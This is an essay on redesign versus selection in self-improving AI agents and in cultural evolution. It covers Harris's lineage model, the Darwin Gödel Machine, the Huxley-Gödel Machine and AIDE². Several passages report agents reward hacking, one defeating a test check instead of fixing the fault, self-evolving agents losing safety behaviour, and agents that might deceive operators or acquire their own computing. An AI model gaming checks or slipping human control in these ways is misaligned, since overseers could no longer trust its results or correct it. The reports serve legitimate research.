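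A child can be fitter than its parent, but its lineage exponent can only be equal or lower, because all the child's descendants are also the parent's. Suppose only one in a thousand of a program's offspring has a lineage that doubles every generation. The parent's lineage then contains at least a thousandth of 2ˢ agents, s generations after that child appears. The factor of a thousandth halves the average growth factor over 10 generations, but lowers it by only 7 per cent over 100 and 0.7 per cent over 1,000. The parent's exponent is therefore at least 2 as well, so a good redesign only realises growth that the parent's lineage could already reach.

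It follows that, if every program has a lineage exponent, the descendants of any program with a lower exponent than the original program eventually shrink to a negligible share, however numerous they are at first. In one of Harris's examples, each program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit, and the change in fitness halves every generation. The original program has a fitness of 1, its successors have 0.5 and 1.5, and fitness can approach 2 but never reach it. After ten generations there are 1,024 possible programs, and only one of them still has an exponent of 2. In the distant future, nearly all programs will descend from that one.

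Some lineages have no exponent. Harris imagines a chain in which each program has exactly one possible successor. Fitness is 1 for a long period, then 2 for a far longer one, then 1 again, and so on. Each period is so much longer than all the earlier ones combined that the average never converges.

The same chain shows that fitness need not increase. All the programs running at one time are identical, so selection has no differences to act on, and average fitness follows the chain even when it drops from 2 to 1. If each program in another chain designed a successor 10 per cent less fit than itself, average fitness would fall to about 12 per cent of its starting value after 20 generations, with no better design left in the population to take over.

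### Copies that never change

One safeguard is to give each program a fixed minimum chance, which Harris calls η (eta), of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. A program could meet this condition by sometimes proposing itself as its successor. Under this condition, the long-run average growth factor cannot fall below η × f\*, where f\* is the highest fitness that the tree allows.

This floor is weak and does not stop average fitness from swinging. In another of Harris's examples, a main line of programs with a fitness of 1 keeps producing side lines, whose fitness alternates between zero and some fixed value below 1. If that value and η are both one half, average fitness eventually alternates between 0.400 and 0.625 forever. The average growth factor, which is the square root of the product of these two numbers, is exactly 0.5, the guaranteed minimum.

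Harris therefore considers a stronger condition, η-locking, in which each program has a chance of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness but can only clone itself. If reachable fitness has an upper limit f\*, Harris proves that average fitness converges to f\* and that almost every running program eventually has a fitness close to f\*.

Suppose f\* is 2 and η is 0.1. An unlocked program leaves at most two successors on average, and at least a tenth of them are locked, so the unlocked part of the population can multiply by at most 1.8 each generation. Some program in the tree has a fitness of, say, 1.99. Once it has produced a locked copy, that copy's descendants multiply by 1.99 every generation and never deteriorate, so they outgrow all the unlocked programs and all the locked copies with lower fitness. The same argument works for any value below 2, so average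 fitness must approach 2.

Locked copies then make up almost the whole population, so few programs still redesign themselves, even though redesign produced the best designs. Even if every unlocked program already had the maximum fitness of 2 and never made a bad change, the unlocked share would fall to about 10 per cent after 22 generations and 1 per cent after 44.

Programs that can still redesign themselves may be rare and yet be the source of every design that succeeds. Harris's Example 6.9 is a line of programs with fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which approach 1 but never reach it. A share η of each unlocked program's offspring are locked copies of it, which can no longer change their design, and the rest are copies of the next program in the line. Each family of locked copies eventually loses out to copies of a later, slightly better design. With η at 0.1, the most common design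 is the 26th in the line after 100 generations, the 92nd after 1,000, and the 303rd after 10,000. Fewer than one program in a thousand is still unlocked after 100 generations, yet the newer designs that the population keeps moving to all come from these few.

The copies that succeed have much older designs than the newest ones. After 10,000 generations, the line has reached its 10,001st program, but the latest designs have not had time to spread because they have so few copies and only a slight fitness advantage. Locking therefore favours designs that are good enough and appeared early enough.

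Locked copies do well in this model partly because Harris assumes that every program must produce some and that each keeps its parent's full fitness forever. But the conclusion does not depend entirely on this assumption. When fitness has an upper limit, no lineage can grow faster in the long run than exact copies of a program at that limit, so even an accidental inability to change would not put such a program at a disadvantage.

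If fitness can rise without limit, programs that redesign themselves need not disappear. Suppose fitness in the improving lineage of the earlier example rises by 10 per cent every generation indefinitely, and a tenth of the lineage's offspring are locked copies. The programs that redesign themselves then settle at about 63 per cent of the population, because each family of locked copies soon falls behind the newest designs.

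If fitness has no upper limit, bad designs may also remain common. Harris gives an example in which fitness rises extremely fast along a line of programs. A share η of each program's offspring are locked copies, a small share are the next program in the line, and the rest are failures that leave no successors. If η is 0.1 and the next program's share is 0.01, failures make up almost 89 per cent of the population even as average fitness grows without bound. This happens because the newest successful program is so fit that its offspring, most of them failures, far outnumber all earlier programs. Harris proves that average fitness must keep reaching new highs, but leaves open whether it can also keep falling back to low levels.

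### Sharing, rivals and control of resources

Harris calls the model extremely simplified and notes that its programs cannot communicate, form coalitions, merge their code or reuse parts of other programs. They also cannot change how they design successors in response to the current state of the population. Each of these assumptions affects which redesign policies selection favours.

Sharing can reverse the result of the two-lineage example. Suppose members of the fixed lineage still do no searching, but can copy the improving lineage's design from one generation earlier. Because they devote no resources to searching, they leave 1.2 × 1/1.1, or about 1.09, times as many successors as the searchers. The improving lineage's size relative to its copiers then falls by about 8 per cent every generation, and if it disappears, the copiers will have nothing new to copy. If copying took two generations,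 the searchers would instead have a slight advantage of about 1 per cent. Selection therefore favours searching only if searchers keep their improvements to themselves for nearly two generations.

Exchanging genes has a similar effect in microbes. *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast* describes the standard expectation that sexual reproduction separates mutator genes from the good mutations they produce, leaving the mutators with only the harmful ones. In *Mutational Spectrum Drives the Rise of Mutator Bacteria*, the spread of mutators depends on cells not exchanging genes and on large improvements still being available. Second-order selection on redesign policies should therefore be strongest among agents that pass improvements only to their own successors, and weak where every useful change soon becomes public.

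Harris also gives each program a fixed fitness that does not depend on which other programs are running, so a locked copy never loses fitness. In a market, a copy of last year's agent may lose customers as better agents appear, even though its code is unchanged. If its fitness fell by 2 per cent per generation, it would lose half its fitness in about 35 generations, and selection would again favour lineages that kept redesigning themselves.

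Experiments support the idea that changing conditions favour the capacity to change. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress in Escherichia coli* reports that the mutation rates of bacteria evolving tolerance to ethanol fell quickly while researchers held the ethanol concentration constant. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* describes experiments with self-copying computer programs in Avida, a system for studying evolution in software. Under certain patterns of environmental change, the programs' mutation rates and the effects of their mutations evolved in ways that made later innovation easier.

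An agent that can observe its rivals could copy itself while it is ahead and search only when others overtake it. Copying takes few resources, so the agent would avoid much of the searching lineage's resource use. Selection would then act on the agent's rule for when to search. Harris's model cannot represent this because a program's design kernel stays the same whatever its rivals do.

The assumption that humans control resources has the widest effects. As long as people allocate the computing, they can decide both which agents do well and how long a redesign policy has to produce results. An operator who compares the two lineages by size will prefer the fixed one until the fifth generation, while an operator who tests the latest agents will prefer the improving one from the third. Operators can also impose something like η-locking by keeping old versions and running them again. These powers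 don't ensure that fitness matches what people want, and Harris uses the same model to show how selection could reward deceiving them.

If agents obtained their own computing, nobody would set their fitness, which would depend partly on their skill at obtaining and keeping resources. Locked copies would then exist only if some agents chose to make them or lost the ability to change. Operators could no longer protect a slow but promising redesign policy from faster rivals.

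## Experiments with coding agents that rewrite themselves

Since 2025, several research groups have let coding agents rewrite their own code while people kept control of the computing resources. The language model inside each agent stays fixed, so successive versions differ in their harness, prompts and tools. These systems use both redesign and selection, and researchers can remove part of either one and rerun the experiment to measure the difference.

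### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for an agent built on a language model, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, and then repeats four steps:

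1. **Choice of parent.** An archive holds every working agent so far. The system draws one at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
2. **Self-edit.** Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. **Test.** On SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, the new agent attempts ten tasks. It attempts 50 more if it can still edit code, and another 140 if it ranks among the two best agents so far and solves over 40 per cent.
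4. **Retention.** The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

Deliberate redesign happens only in the self-edit, and much of the foresight there comes from o1, which never changes and which no agent inherits. Selection happens mainly in the choice of parent, because the archive accepts any agent that works. Zhang and colleagues wrote that rule. An agent's weight in the draw is

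1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine working children has a weight of 0.05. A childless agent that solves only 20 per cent has almost the same weight, 0.047. The more a design has already reproduced, the less likely it is to reproduce again, which makes it hard for one lineage to take over. Natural selection includes no such safeguard.

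After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on a sample and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. One useful edit added a tool for replacing a passage of text without rewriting the whole file. Another made the agent try again if its first attempt changed only test files.

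These scores are now of historical interest, because the SWE-bench agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and the benchmark has lost much of its credibility. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and that at least 59.4 per cent of 138 problems that models often failed had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, rates the benchmark "Flawed". These defects have less effect on comparisons between versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine, because every version used the same model and took the same kind of test.

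### Removing self-improvement or the archive

Zhang and colleagues ran several reduced versions of the system, which differ in who makes the edits and which agent they start from:

| Version | Which agent makes the edit | Which agent gets edited next | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | – | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | The parent itself | Any agent in the archive, by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |
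| Greedy choice | The parent itself | The best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-improvement | Always the starting agent | Any agent in the archive, by weight | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | The parent itself | The latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without self-improvement still plans its edits, but the starting agent always does the rewriting, so the agent making the changes never improves even if the designs do. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, while the full system gained 30. The 11-point difference is evidence that better coding agents are also better at redesigning themselves. About 51 per cent of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent in the version without self-improvement.

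Without the archive, the newest working agent replaces its parent even if it scores worse. This is close to deliberate redesign with no selection except the removal of broken agents, and it gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. Always editing the best agent so far brought SWE-bench to 39.7 per cent, and allowing every archived agent to become a parent added another ten points. The lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent twice included an agent that scored lower than its parent. Always editing the best agent so far would have abandoned the lineage at the first of these.

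The contributions of self-improvement and the archive overlap. Self-improvement adds 11 points when the archive is present, and the archive adds 27 when self-improvement is present. These sum to 38 points, more than the total gain of 30. An agent that has become better at redesign can still make a bad edit, and without an archive all its successors build on that edit.

None of the versions replaced planned edits with random ones, so the experiment does not compare foresight with blind variation. Random changes would probably break a program of this size nearly every time, but planned edits often broke it too, since almost half of the full system's new agents could no longer edit code. The comparison was also unequal because a run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000. Three runs of the full system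 on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so differences of a point or two between versions could easily be due to chance.

Some of the improvements also depended on the model inside the agent. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 per cent, against 19.0 per cent for the starting agent with the same model. But the best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, scored only about one point higher than the starting agent when both used either of two Claude models. A harness adapted to one model may lose its advantage with another.

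### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high scorers as parents on the assumption that a better programmer will make better changes to its own program. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. Using completed family trees of self-editing agents, they measured the correlation between the score used to choose parents and the best score among each agent's descendants (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), an earlier system that edits its best version so far. On Polyglot, it was 0.38 and 0.27 respectively.

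The Huxley-Gödel Machine pools the test results of an agent with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its two children solve 8 and 7, while agent B solves 9 of 20 and its children solve 12 and 13. A system that uses only an agent's own score would edit A first. Pooling gives A's family 27 successes out of 60 and B's family 34, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to edit B. To allow for uncertainty, it draws a plausible success rate at random for each family, based on these counts, and edits the agent whose family has the highest draw.

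After removing the test results that overlapped most directly with the score they were trying to predict, Wang and colleagues found that the pooled measure had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant's score on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Part of the measure's advantage comes from averaging more results.

The final scores are weaker evidence than the correlations. Each system started with the same agent, which solved 40 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, and was allowed 800 tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 per cent, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 and SICA 50.0, although SICA ran into repeated errors before using half its allowance. The top two systems were only two tasks apart out of 60, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half as much computing time as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Because of concerns about leaked SWE-bench problems, Wang and colleagues also tested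 a later agent on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench-Live. It solved 27.0 per cent of the tasks, against 24.7 per cent for the previous leader.

Pooling results amounts to deliberate second-order selection. The system may keep editing a mediocre agent because its successors have done well, much as the less fit lineage in Lenski's bacteria eventually won because better mutations were still available to it. Like Harris's lineage exponent, the measure depends on a design's descendants, but it counts the tasks they solve rather than the descendants themselves.

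### Is an improved agent a better redesigner?

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent edits itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AIDE², that separates the agent proposing changes from the agent being changed. A research agent, which engineers at Weco AI had built over two years, proposes rewrites of a simpler agent. The rewritten agent has a fixed budget to improve code on tasks such as training a model or solving a scheduling puzzle. It sees a public score while it works, but hidden tests determine its grade. A rewrite becomes the starting point for later ones only if its grade beats the best so far.

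Over eight days the human-built agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven met this condition. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-built agent's 0.749. On four benchmarks not used for selection, the last accepted agent did at least as well as the human-built one. An agent accepted 38 rounds earlier beat the last one on two of the four, so a higher grade did not mean better results on every benchmark.

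Several rewrites changed how the agent searches for solutions. The starting agent always refined its best attempt, while the final one maintained attempts in five styles and regularly reworked the best of them in another style. The rule for choosing between agents stayed equally greedy throughout, but it selected an agent with a less greedy search.

The final agent produced by AIDE² has a rule meant to stop it from picking solutions that scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed the rule on the test runs, they found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose. Because AIDE² accepts or rejects whole agents, a useless feature can persist as long as the agent that carries it does well. A planned edit can therefore hitchhike, as a broken repair gene does in bacteria. Srikanth and colleagues say they do not know which parts of the final agent improve its performance.

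They also tested whether an improved agent makes a better redesigner. Starting from the agent accepted at step 47, they ran 50 more rounds three times with that agent proposing the rewrites and three times with the human-built agent doing so. Final grades averaged 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The improved agent got close to its final level in about 20 rounds, compared with about 40 for the human-built one, but the runs varied too much for three of each to show whether it is the better redesigner. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that can edit its own harness, but so far all its discoveries have come from the unmodified version.

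The 11-point difference in the Darwin Gödel Machine is therefore the clearest evidence here that agents get better at redesigning themselves as they improve, but it is not strong enough to show that the gains would keep accelerating.

### Changes outside the test

An agent can change in ways that its tests do not measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve through their own experience. They found harmful changes even in agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. After agents accumulated memories of past work, their safety training became less effective. When agents wrote and reused their own tools, they sometimes introduced security flaws.

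Neither change requires competition between lineages, since an agent can keep acting on a bad lesson in its own notes. Selection would help remove the lesson only if the evaluator tested for its effects or the lesson also made the agent worse at its work.

AIDE², by contrast, did less reward hacking as it rewrote itself. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. To test for it, Srikanth and colleagues asked agents to write faster code for graphics processors, then checked whether the speed-up remained when the code ran inside a full training program. The starting agent reward-hacked in 55 per cent of 38 cases, the agent accepted at step 47 in 39 per cent, and the final agent in 32 per cent. The human-built agent did so in 39 per cent.

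Srikanth and colleagues note that they never explicitly selected for this improvement. But the hidden tests may have favored it indirectly, since an agent that pursued a higher public score at the expense of real quality would tend to get a lower grade. The final agent had also acquired an instruction to prefer solutions that would work on unseen data, though the researchers do not know which rewrites reduced the hacking. One rewrite repaired a scoring program that failed every case in a task whenever one case failed. This made the grading fairer, but it also meant that an agent's edit had affected how its work was graded.

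In a separate Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, one agent earned a perfect score by defeating a check instead of fixing the fault the check was meant to detect. Another agent partly fixed the fault but scored lower, so selecting for high scores would favour the wrong agent. Zhang and colleagues found that agents exploited the scoring more often when they could see the code that checked them. The experiment is a small example of the problem behind Lo and Zhao's theorem about evaluators with the wrong target.

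### Copying without a designer

Evolution can also produce problem-solving programs when nothing plans the changes. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with 524,288 random programs, each 32 bytes long. They divided the programs among 32 grids and gave each grid its own polynomial to calculate. In every round, each program had a 1 in 64 chance of having one byte replaced with a random value.

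The researchers did not give the programs a built-in way to reproduce. Each program first attempted its grid's calculation. A program that succeeded always met another program, unless the researchers had added a penalty for slow calculation, and one that failed had a 30 per cent chance of doing so. When two programs met, the computer joined them end to end, ran the result for a limited number of steps, and split whatever was in memory back into two programs. A program could spread only if its own instructions happened to copy it over its partner.

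Programs that copied themselves arose from the random code and took over the grids. The earliest common type used all 32 bytes for copying. As it spread, it overwrote programs that could do the calculations, and the number of solved tasks fell. Later, a type that copied a whole block of memory with a single instruction took over. It needed only a few bytes for copying, so the rest of the program could evolve to solve the task, and the number of solved tasks rose again.

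The compact type also withstood mutation better, and it eventually took over even when the researchers turned off the link between calculation and meeting, though more slowly. When they removed the block-copy instruction and its close relatives from the language, another compact type evolved that copied one byte at a time in a loop. It consistently replaced the early type when the calculation test was on, but without the test the change was still incomplete after ten million rounds. The test therefore influenced how the programs copied themselves, although it checked only calculation.

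The hardest calculations were complex polynomials, and a population that worked on only one of them in isolation failed, even when the researchers rewarded partial progress. Programs solved such polynomials reliably when the grids had different tasks and a few of the pairings could draw programs from anywhere in the whole population. Solutions to easier polynomials then served as steps towards harder ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive had a similar effect because it kept designs available that were not the best at the time but had better descendants.

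### Limits of the current designs

The four main systems divide the work differently between planning and selection:

| System | Source of new designs | Number of designs | What determines which designs have successors | What happens to a losing design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | o1 proposes an edit and the agent makes it | About 40 working agents per run | A formula that the researchers wrote | It stays in the archive and may become a parent later |
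| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent edits itself | About 55 agents in 800 tests | The pooled score of the agent and its descendants | It stays in the family tree |
| AIDE² | A human-built agent rewrites a simpler one | 100 per run | The highest grade on hidden tests | It remains on record, but later rewrites start from the best agent |
| Digital soup | Random mutation and meetings between programs | 524,288 at a time | The programs' own copying code, and a test that affects how often they meet | Another program overwrites it |

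Each agent is expensive to test, so the populations are small. With only a few dozen designs, one lucky score can affect everything that follows. Srikanth and colleagues warn that in AIDE² a single mistaken acceptance could derail the later search. Two further complete runs accepted two and four rewrites, compared with seven in the earlier run.

People also wrote the selection rules, and the agents could not change them. Zhang and colleagues kept the rule for choosing parents fixed partly because improving it too could take exponentially more computing. Later systems are loosening this restriction. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), Group-Evolving Agents combines changes from different branches of the family tree. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets a reviewer agent evolve alongside the coding agents it helps to judge, although a full benchmark test still follows the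 review.

The coding agents in these experiments do not compete for their own survival. A high score makes an agent more likely to be the starting point for another edit, but it does not give that agent more computing time to use as it likes. A low-scoring agent does not need to avoid deletion, because its files stay on record. Agents therefore gain nothing by copying themselves faster, hoarding resources or resisting replacement, and the experiments cannot show whether selection would favour such behaviour if agents did gain from it. Boudry argued that the Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeder scenario, and the same is true of the other experiments.

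The programs in the digital soup compete for space, but they cannot plan. An experiment in which planning agents must compete for the computing time they run on would test more directly whether foresight can outweigh selection. Running it would also mean deliberately building a small version of the ecosystem that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn about.

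## What human culture and firms show about planning and selection

Human societies already contain planners who compete. People think ahead and teach one another what they learn, and companies with bad plans close. Anthropologists, psychologists and economists have argued for decades about how much of the resulting change comes from planning and how much from selection.

### Guided variation, biased copying and selection

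In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, Boyd and Richerson (1985) treat culture as a second system of inheritance alongside genes and distinguish several forces that change it. Guided variation occurs when people learn something from others, improve it through their own experience and pass on the improved version. Biased transmission occurs when learners prefer some of the variants they see. They may judge the variants themselves, copy whoever seems successful, or copy the majority. Natural selection of cultural variants occurs when a variant affects whether the people who have it get to teach others. If fishermen who ignore storm clouds drown before they train any apprentices, caution will spread even if nobody compares the two habits.

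People can learn a cultural variant from someone who is not their parent, so a habit such as having few children can spread even though it lowers biological fitness.

Suppose the canoes on an island average four metres in length, and the best length is six. If every builder experiments and closes a tenth of the gap between the canoe he learned to build and the ideal one, the average rises to 4.2 metres. This happens whether all the canoes started at four metres or half started at three and half at five. Now suppose that nobody experiments, but each apprentice looks at two canoes at random and copies the longer one. Starting from equal numbers of three-metre and five-metre canoes, three quarters of the apprentices see at least one five-metre canoe, so the average rises to 4.5 metres. If every canoe is four metres long, copying leaves the average unchanged.

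Boyd and Richerson found that the strength of guided variation does not depend on how much variety the population holds, whereas biased copying and natural selection need variety to act on. In the Price equation, guided variation belongs to the transmission term, and the other two forces belong to the selection term if pupils count as their teachers' descendants.

The forces can be compared more exactly when there are only two variants. Let q be the share of people who have the better one. If a fraction a of those who learned the worse variant discover the better one for themselves, guided variation raises q by

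a × (1 − q)

in each generation. Biased copying works only where learners can see both variants, so it raises q by

B × q × (1 − q)

where B measures how strongly learners prefer the better variant. Natural selection has nearly the same form when it is weak, with the advantage in gaining pupils in place of B. If a is 0.05 and B is 0.2, the gains per generation are:

| Share with the better variant | Gain from guided variation | Gain from biased copying |
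|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.018 |

Guided variation is the stronger force until q reaches a/B, which is a quarter here. After that, most people who improve do so by copying. If learning is slow and copying is easy, a/B is small and biased copying becomes the stronger force almost at once. Natural selection dominates when people cannot tell which variant is better, because a and B are then both close to zero. For example, if one way of preparing a root removes a poison that takes years to cause illness, people will learn little about its benefit by experimenting or watching their neighbours, but those who prepare the root that way will live longer and teach more apprentices.

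Copying the majority is an exception, since it favours whatever is already common. Henrich and Boyd, in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, cite a simple model in which this habit was adaptive where environments differ from place to place. It would still work against a better variant while it was rare.

### When everyone makes the same change

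Some anthropologists doubt that selection matters much in culture, because people rarely copy ideas exactly. Instead, people rebuild an idea from what they saw or heard, and they tend to change it in similar ways. Henrich and Boyd (2002) set out this objection, which implies that mutation-like processes shape culture much more than selection-like ones.

Acerbi and Mesoudi, in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about*, describe an experiment in which participants passed accounts of everyday events along a chain, each working from the previous person's recollection. Details such as opening the door and sitting down at a table gradually became "he went to a restaurant", a phrase that the original account did not contain. No version had to outcompete another for this to happen, because the participants all knew what going to a restaurant involves and independently made the same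 kind of change.

Such changes need not be improvements, which is why *Culture without copying or selection* separates them from guided variation. The distinction probably matters for AI agents, because a thousand agents built on the same language model will often propose similar edits for similar problems. If the model tends to add unnecessary checks, all thousand lineages may become slower together, and selection among them can do little to correct the mistake because they differ so little.

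Whether a change counts as selection can also depend on what one treats as the population. Morin's *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* uses the example of portraits, which over time more often showed the sitter looking straight at the viewer. If the portraits are the population, the change may have come from painters selectively copying successful portraits, most of which had a direct gaze. If the painters are the population, it may have come from each painter learning an elder's style and then making direct gazes more prominent in it. Similarly, when an agent replaces its prompt with a popular one, a researcher who counts prompts sees one prompt outcompeting another, while a researcher who counts agents sees an agent redesigning itself.

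### The dispute over foresight

In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that even insight depends on trial and error. To learn something really new, a thinker has to try possibilities without knowing which will work, and then keep those that do. The trials can be imagined, which makes them quick and safe, but they are still blind. Campbell accepted that knowledge and reasoning let people skip many useless trials, but he argued that people had acquired these shortcuts through earlier blind variation and selection.

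He called a search "blind" if it is done without knowing beforehand where the target is, so a blind search need not be random. A ship's radar sweeps the horizon methodically, but it sends its beam in every direction because the positions of other ships aren't known in advance. The captain can then use the results to steer deliberately.

Critics reply that inventors have goals. Mesoudi quotes several of these critics, including the sociologist Ted Benton, who stresses that people act intentionally to bring about outcomes they anticipate, and the psychologist Nick Chater, who writes that culture is the work of "sighted watchmakers". Some of this disagreement is about different stages of the same process. An inventor who wants a longer-lasting light bulb may have to test hundreds of materials without knowing which will last. Her goal determines what she tests and keeps, so the trials are blind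 only within that range.

In *Foresight in cultural evolution*, Mesoudi (2007) gives three reasons why foresight does not rule out a Darwinian account of culture. He argues that critics of this account confuse foresight with clairvoyance. If people could see the future, their innovations would be perfect immediately, leaving no role for selection. Real planners only predict, and some of their predictions are wrong.

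He also argues that biology has a kind of foresight. Starving *E. coli* bacteria raise their mutation rate when new abilities are most useful, although this does not make helpful mutations more likely than harmful ones. Rats readily learn to associate sickness with tastes and smells, but not with sights and sounds, and this bias is usually correct because food causes most stomach illness. Blind selection produced these biases, which now steer what animals try and learn. Foresight can therefore be a product of selection and continue to evolve by it.

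The remaining argument is that human foresight is worse than people think. Thomas Edison intended his 1877 phonograph mainly for office dictation and opposed its use for music, which became its main purpose. Accidents contributed to the discovery of penicillin, X-rays and Teflon. In experiments, people underestimate how long their own projects will take. Edison's successes owed much to a few general rules, such as pursuing several lines of investigation at once, which raised his chances without helping him predict which line would succeed. Mesoudi concludes that cultural change is much less guided than the critics assume, and that foresight is no reason to reject a Darwinian theory of culture.

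His point about clairvoyance is sound but limited, since a planner who is right 95 per cent of the time is not clairvoyant but still leaves much less for selection to do than one who guesses. The size of that difference depends on how accurate planners are, and the evidence on their accuracy is anecdotal. Mesoudi acknowledges that researchers may have picked case studies that fit their views, and that the critics rely on anecdotes too. He suggests analysing a systematic database of inventions, and simulating populations whose members range from completely blind to clairvoyant. Lo and Zhao's model partly does the second, though it has only a few kinds of planner.

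### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues, including Boyd and Mesoudi, tested whether a technology can improve without its users understanding it any better. They built a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each, and asked French university students to make it roll down a one-metre track as quickly as possible. Each weight could go in 12 positions, which gives 20,736 possible wheels. The wheel rolls faster with its weights near the axle, which makes it easier to spin, and with extra weight at the top and on the side facing downhill, which gives it a better start. The best wheel is a compromise between the two.

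The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and could see the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Part of the students' pay depended on how well the next person in the chain did. After the attempts, each student predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

Students at the start of the chains averaged 123.6 metres per hour on their last attempt, and those at the end averaged 145.7. The maximum was about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70 per cent of the gap. On the prediction test, the first students averaged 4.60 out of ten and the last averaged 4.47, so scores had not risen.

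Fourteen other chains could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Most theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 got a theory about how near the weights were to the axle, 17 got one about the wheel's balance, 6 got both ideas and 18 got nothing relevant. Students with a theory about only one factor mostly built wheels that fitted it. They did better on test questions about that factor and worse on those about the other. Derex and colleagues say this did no overall harm in a problem with two dimensions, but might in one with many.

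Even without a theory, the students were not searching blindly. They tended to place the wheel's centre of mass either in the middle or in the quarter where it helps. The experiment therefore shows that people can improve something without explaining it correctly, but not that they can do so without any sense of direction.

Critics focused on the test of understanding. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the psychologist François Osiurak points out that the students could answer "no difference" for each pair, which was always wrong. A student who expected the three answers to be equally common would have lost about a third of the marks. For *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues rebuilt the wheel in Lyon, wrote longer tests without that option and added a control group that never used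 the wheel. Both understanding and wheel speed increased. In a later experiment by Osiurak's group, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, participants received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors. The wheels and participants' understanding still improved, and the designs became more alike, which suggests that people were working out the missing parts.

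*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) describes a third version of the experiment, run in Gothenburg with 90 participants in 18 chains. The wheels again got faster, and chains that inherited the two best wheels did no better than chains that inherited the last two. Scores on the prediction test did not correlate with speed. But participants' written theories improved by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations, on a scale from zero to four, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the prediction test was flawed, because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

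The participants' improving theories are not conclusive evidence of understanding either. Every participant after the first could read the previous one's theory, so some may have repeated a good sentence without grasping it. Neither replication shows that understanding caused the improvement, since more experience with the wheel could improve both understanding and performance. It is also unclear what would count as understanding. In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, Heyes calls it a "slippery term" and warns that people in modern Western countries may reason about tools differently from people elsewhere.

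All three laboratories found that speed improves along the chain, but they disagree about whether understanding does. Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. Hadza bow-makers in Tanzania understand some of the mechanical trade-offs in their bows but not others, and some of their choices seem to follow custom.

### Alchian's travellers

The economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, made a similar argument about companies. Economists usually assumed that managers choose whatever brings the most profit. Alchian objected that managers cannot know which choice that is, because each could turn out in many ways. He argued that the assumption isn't needed to explain why surviving firms look well run, because firms that make a profit survive whether they planned it or were lucky.

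He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, the only travellers still moving are on that road. An observer might praise their foresight, although they had none. If the petrol stations moved to another road, different travellers would be able to continue, and traffic would shift without anyone having changed direction.

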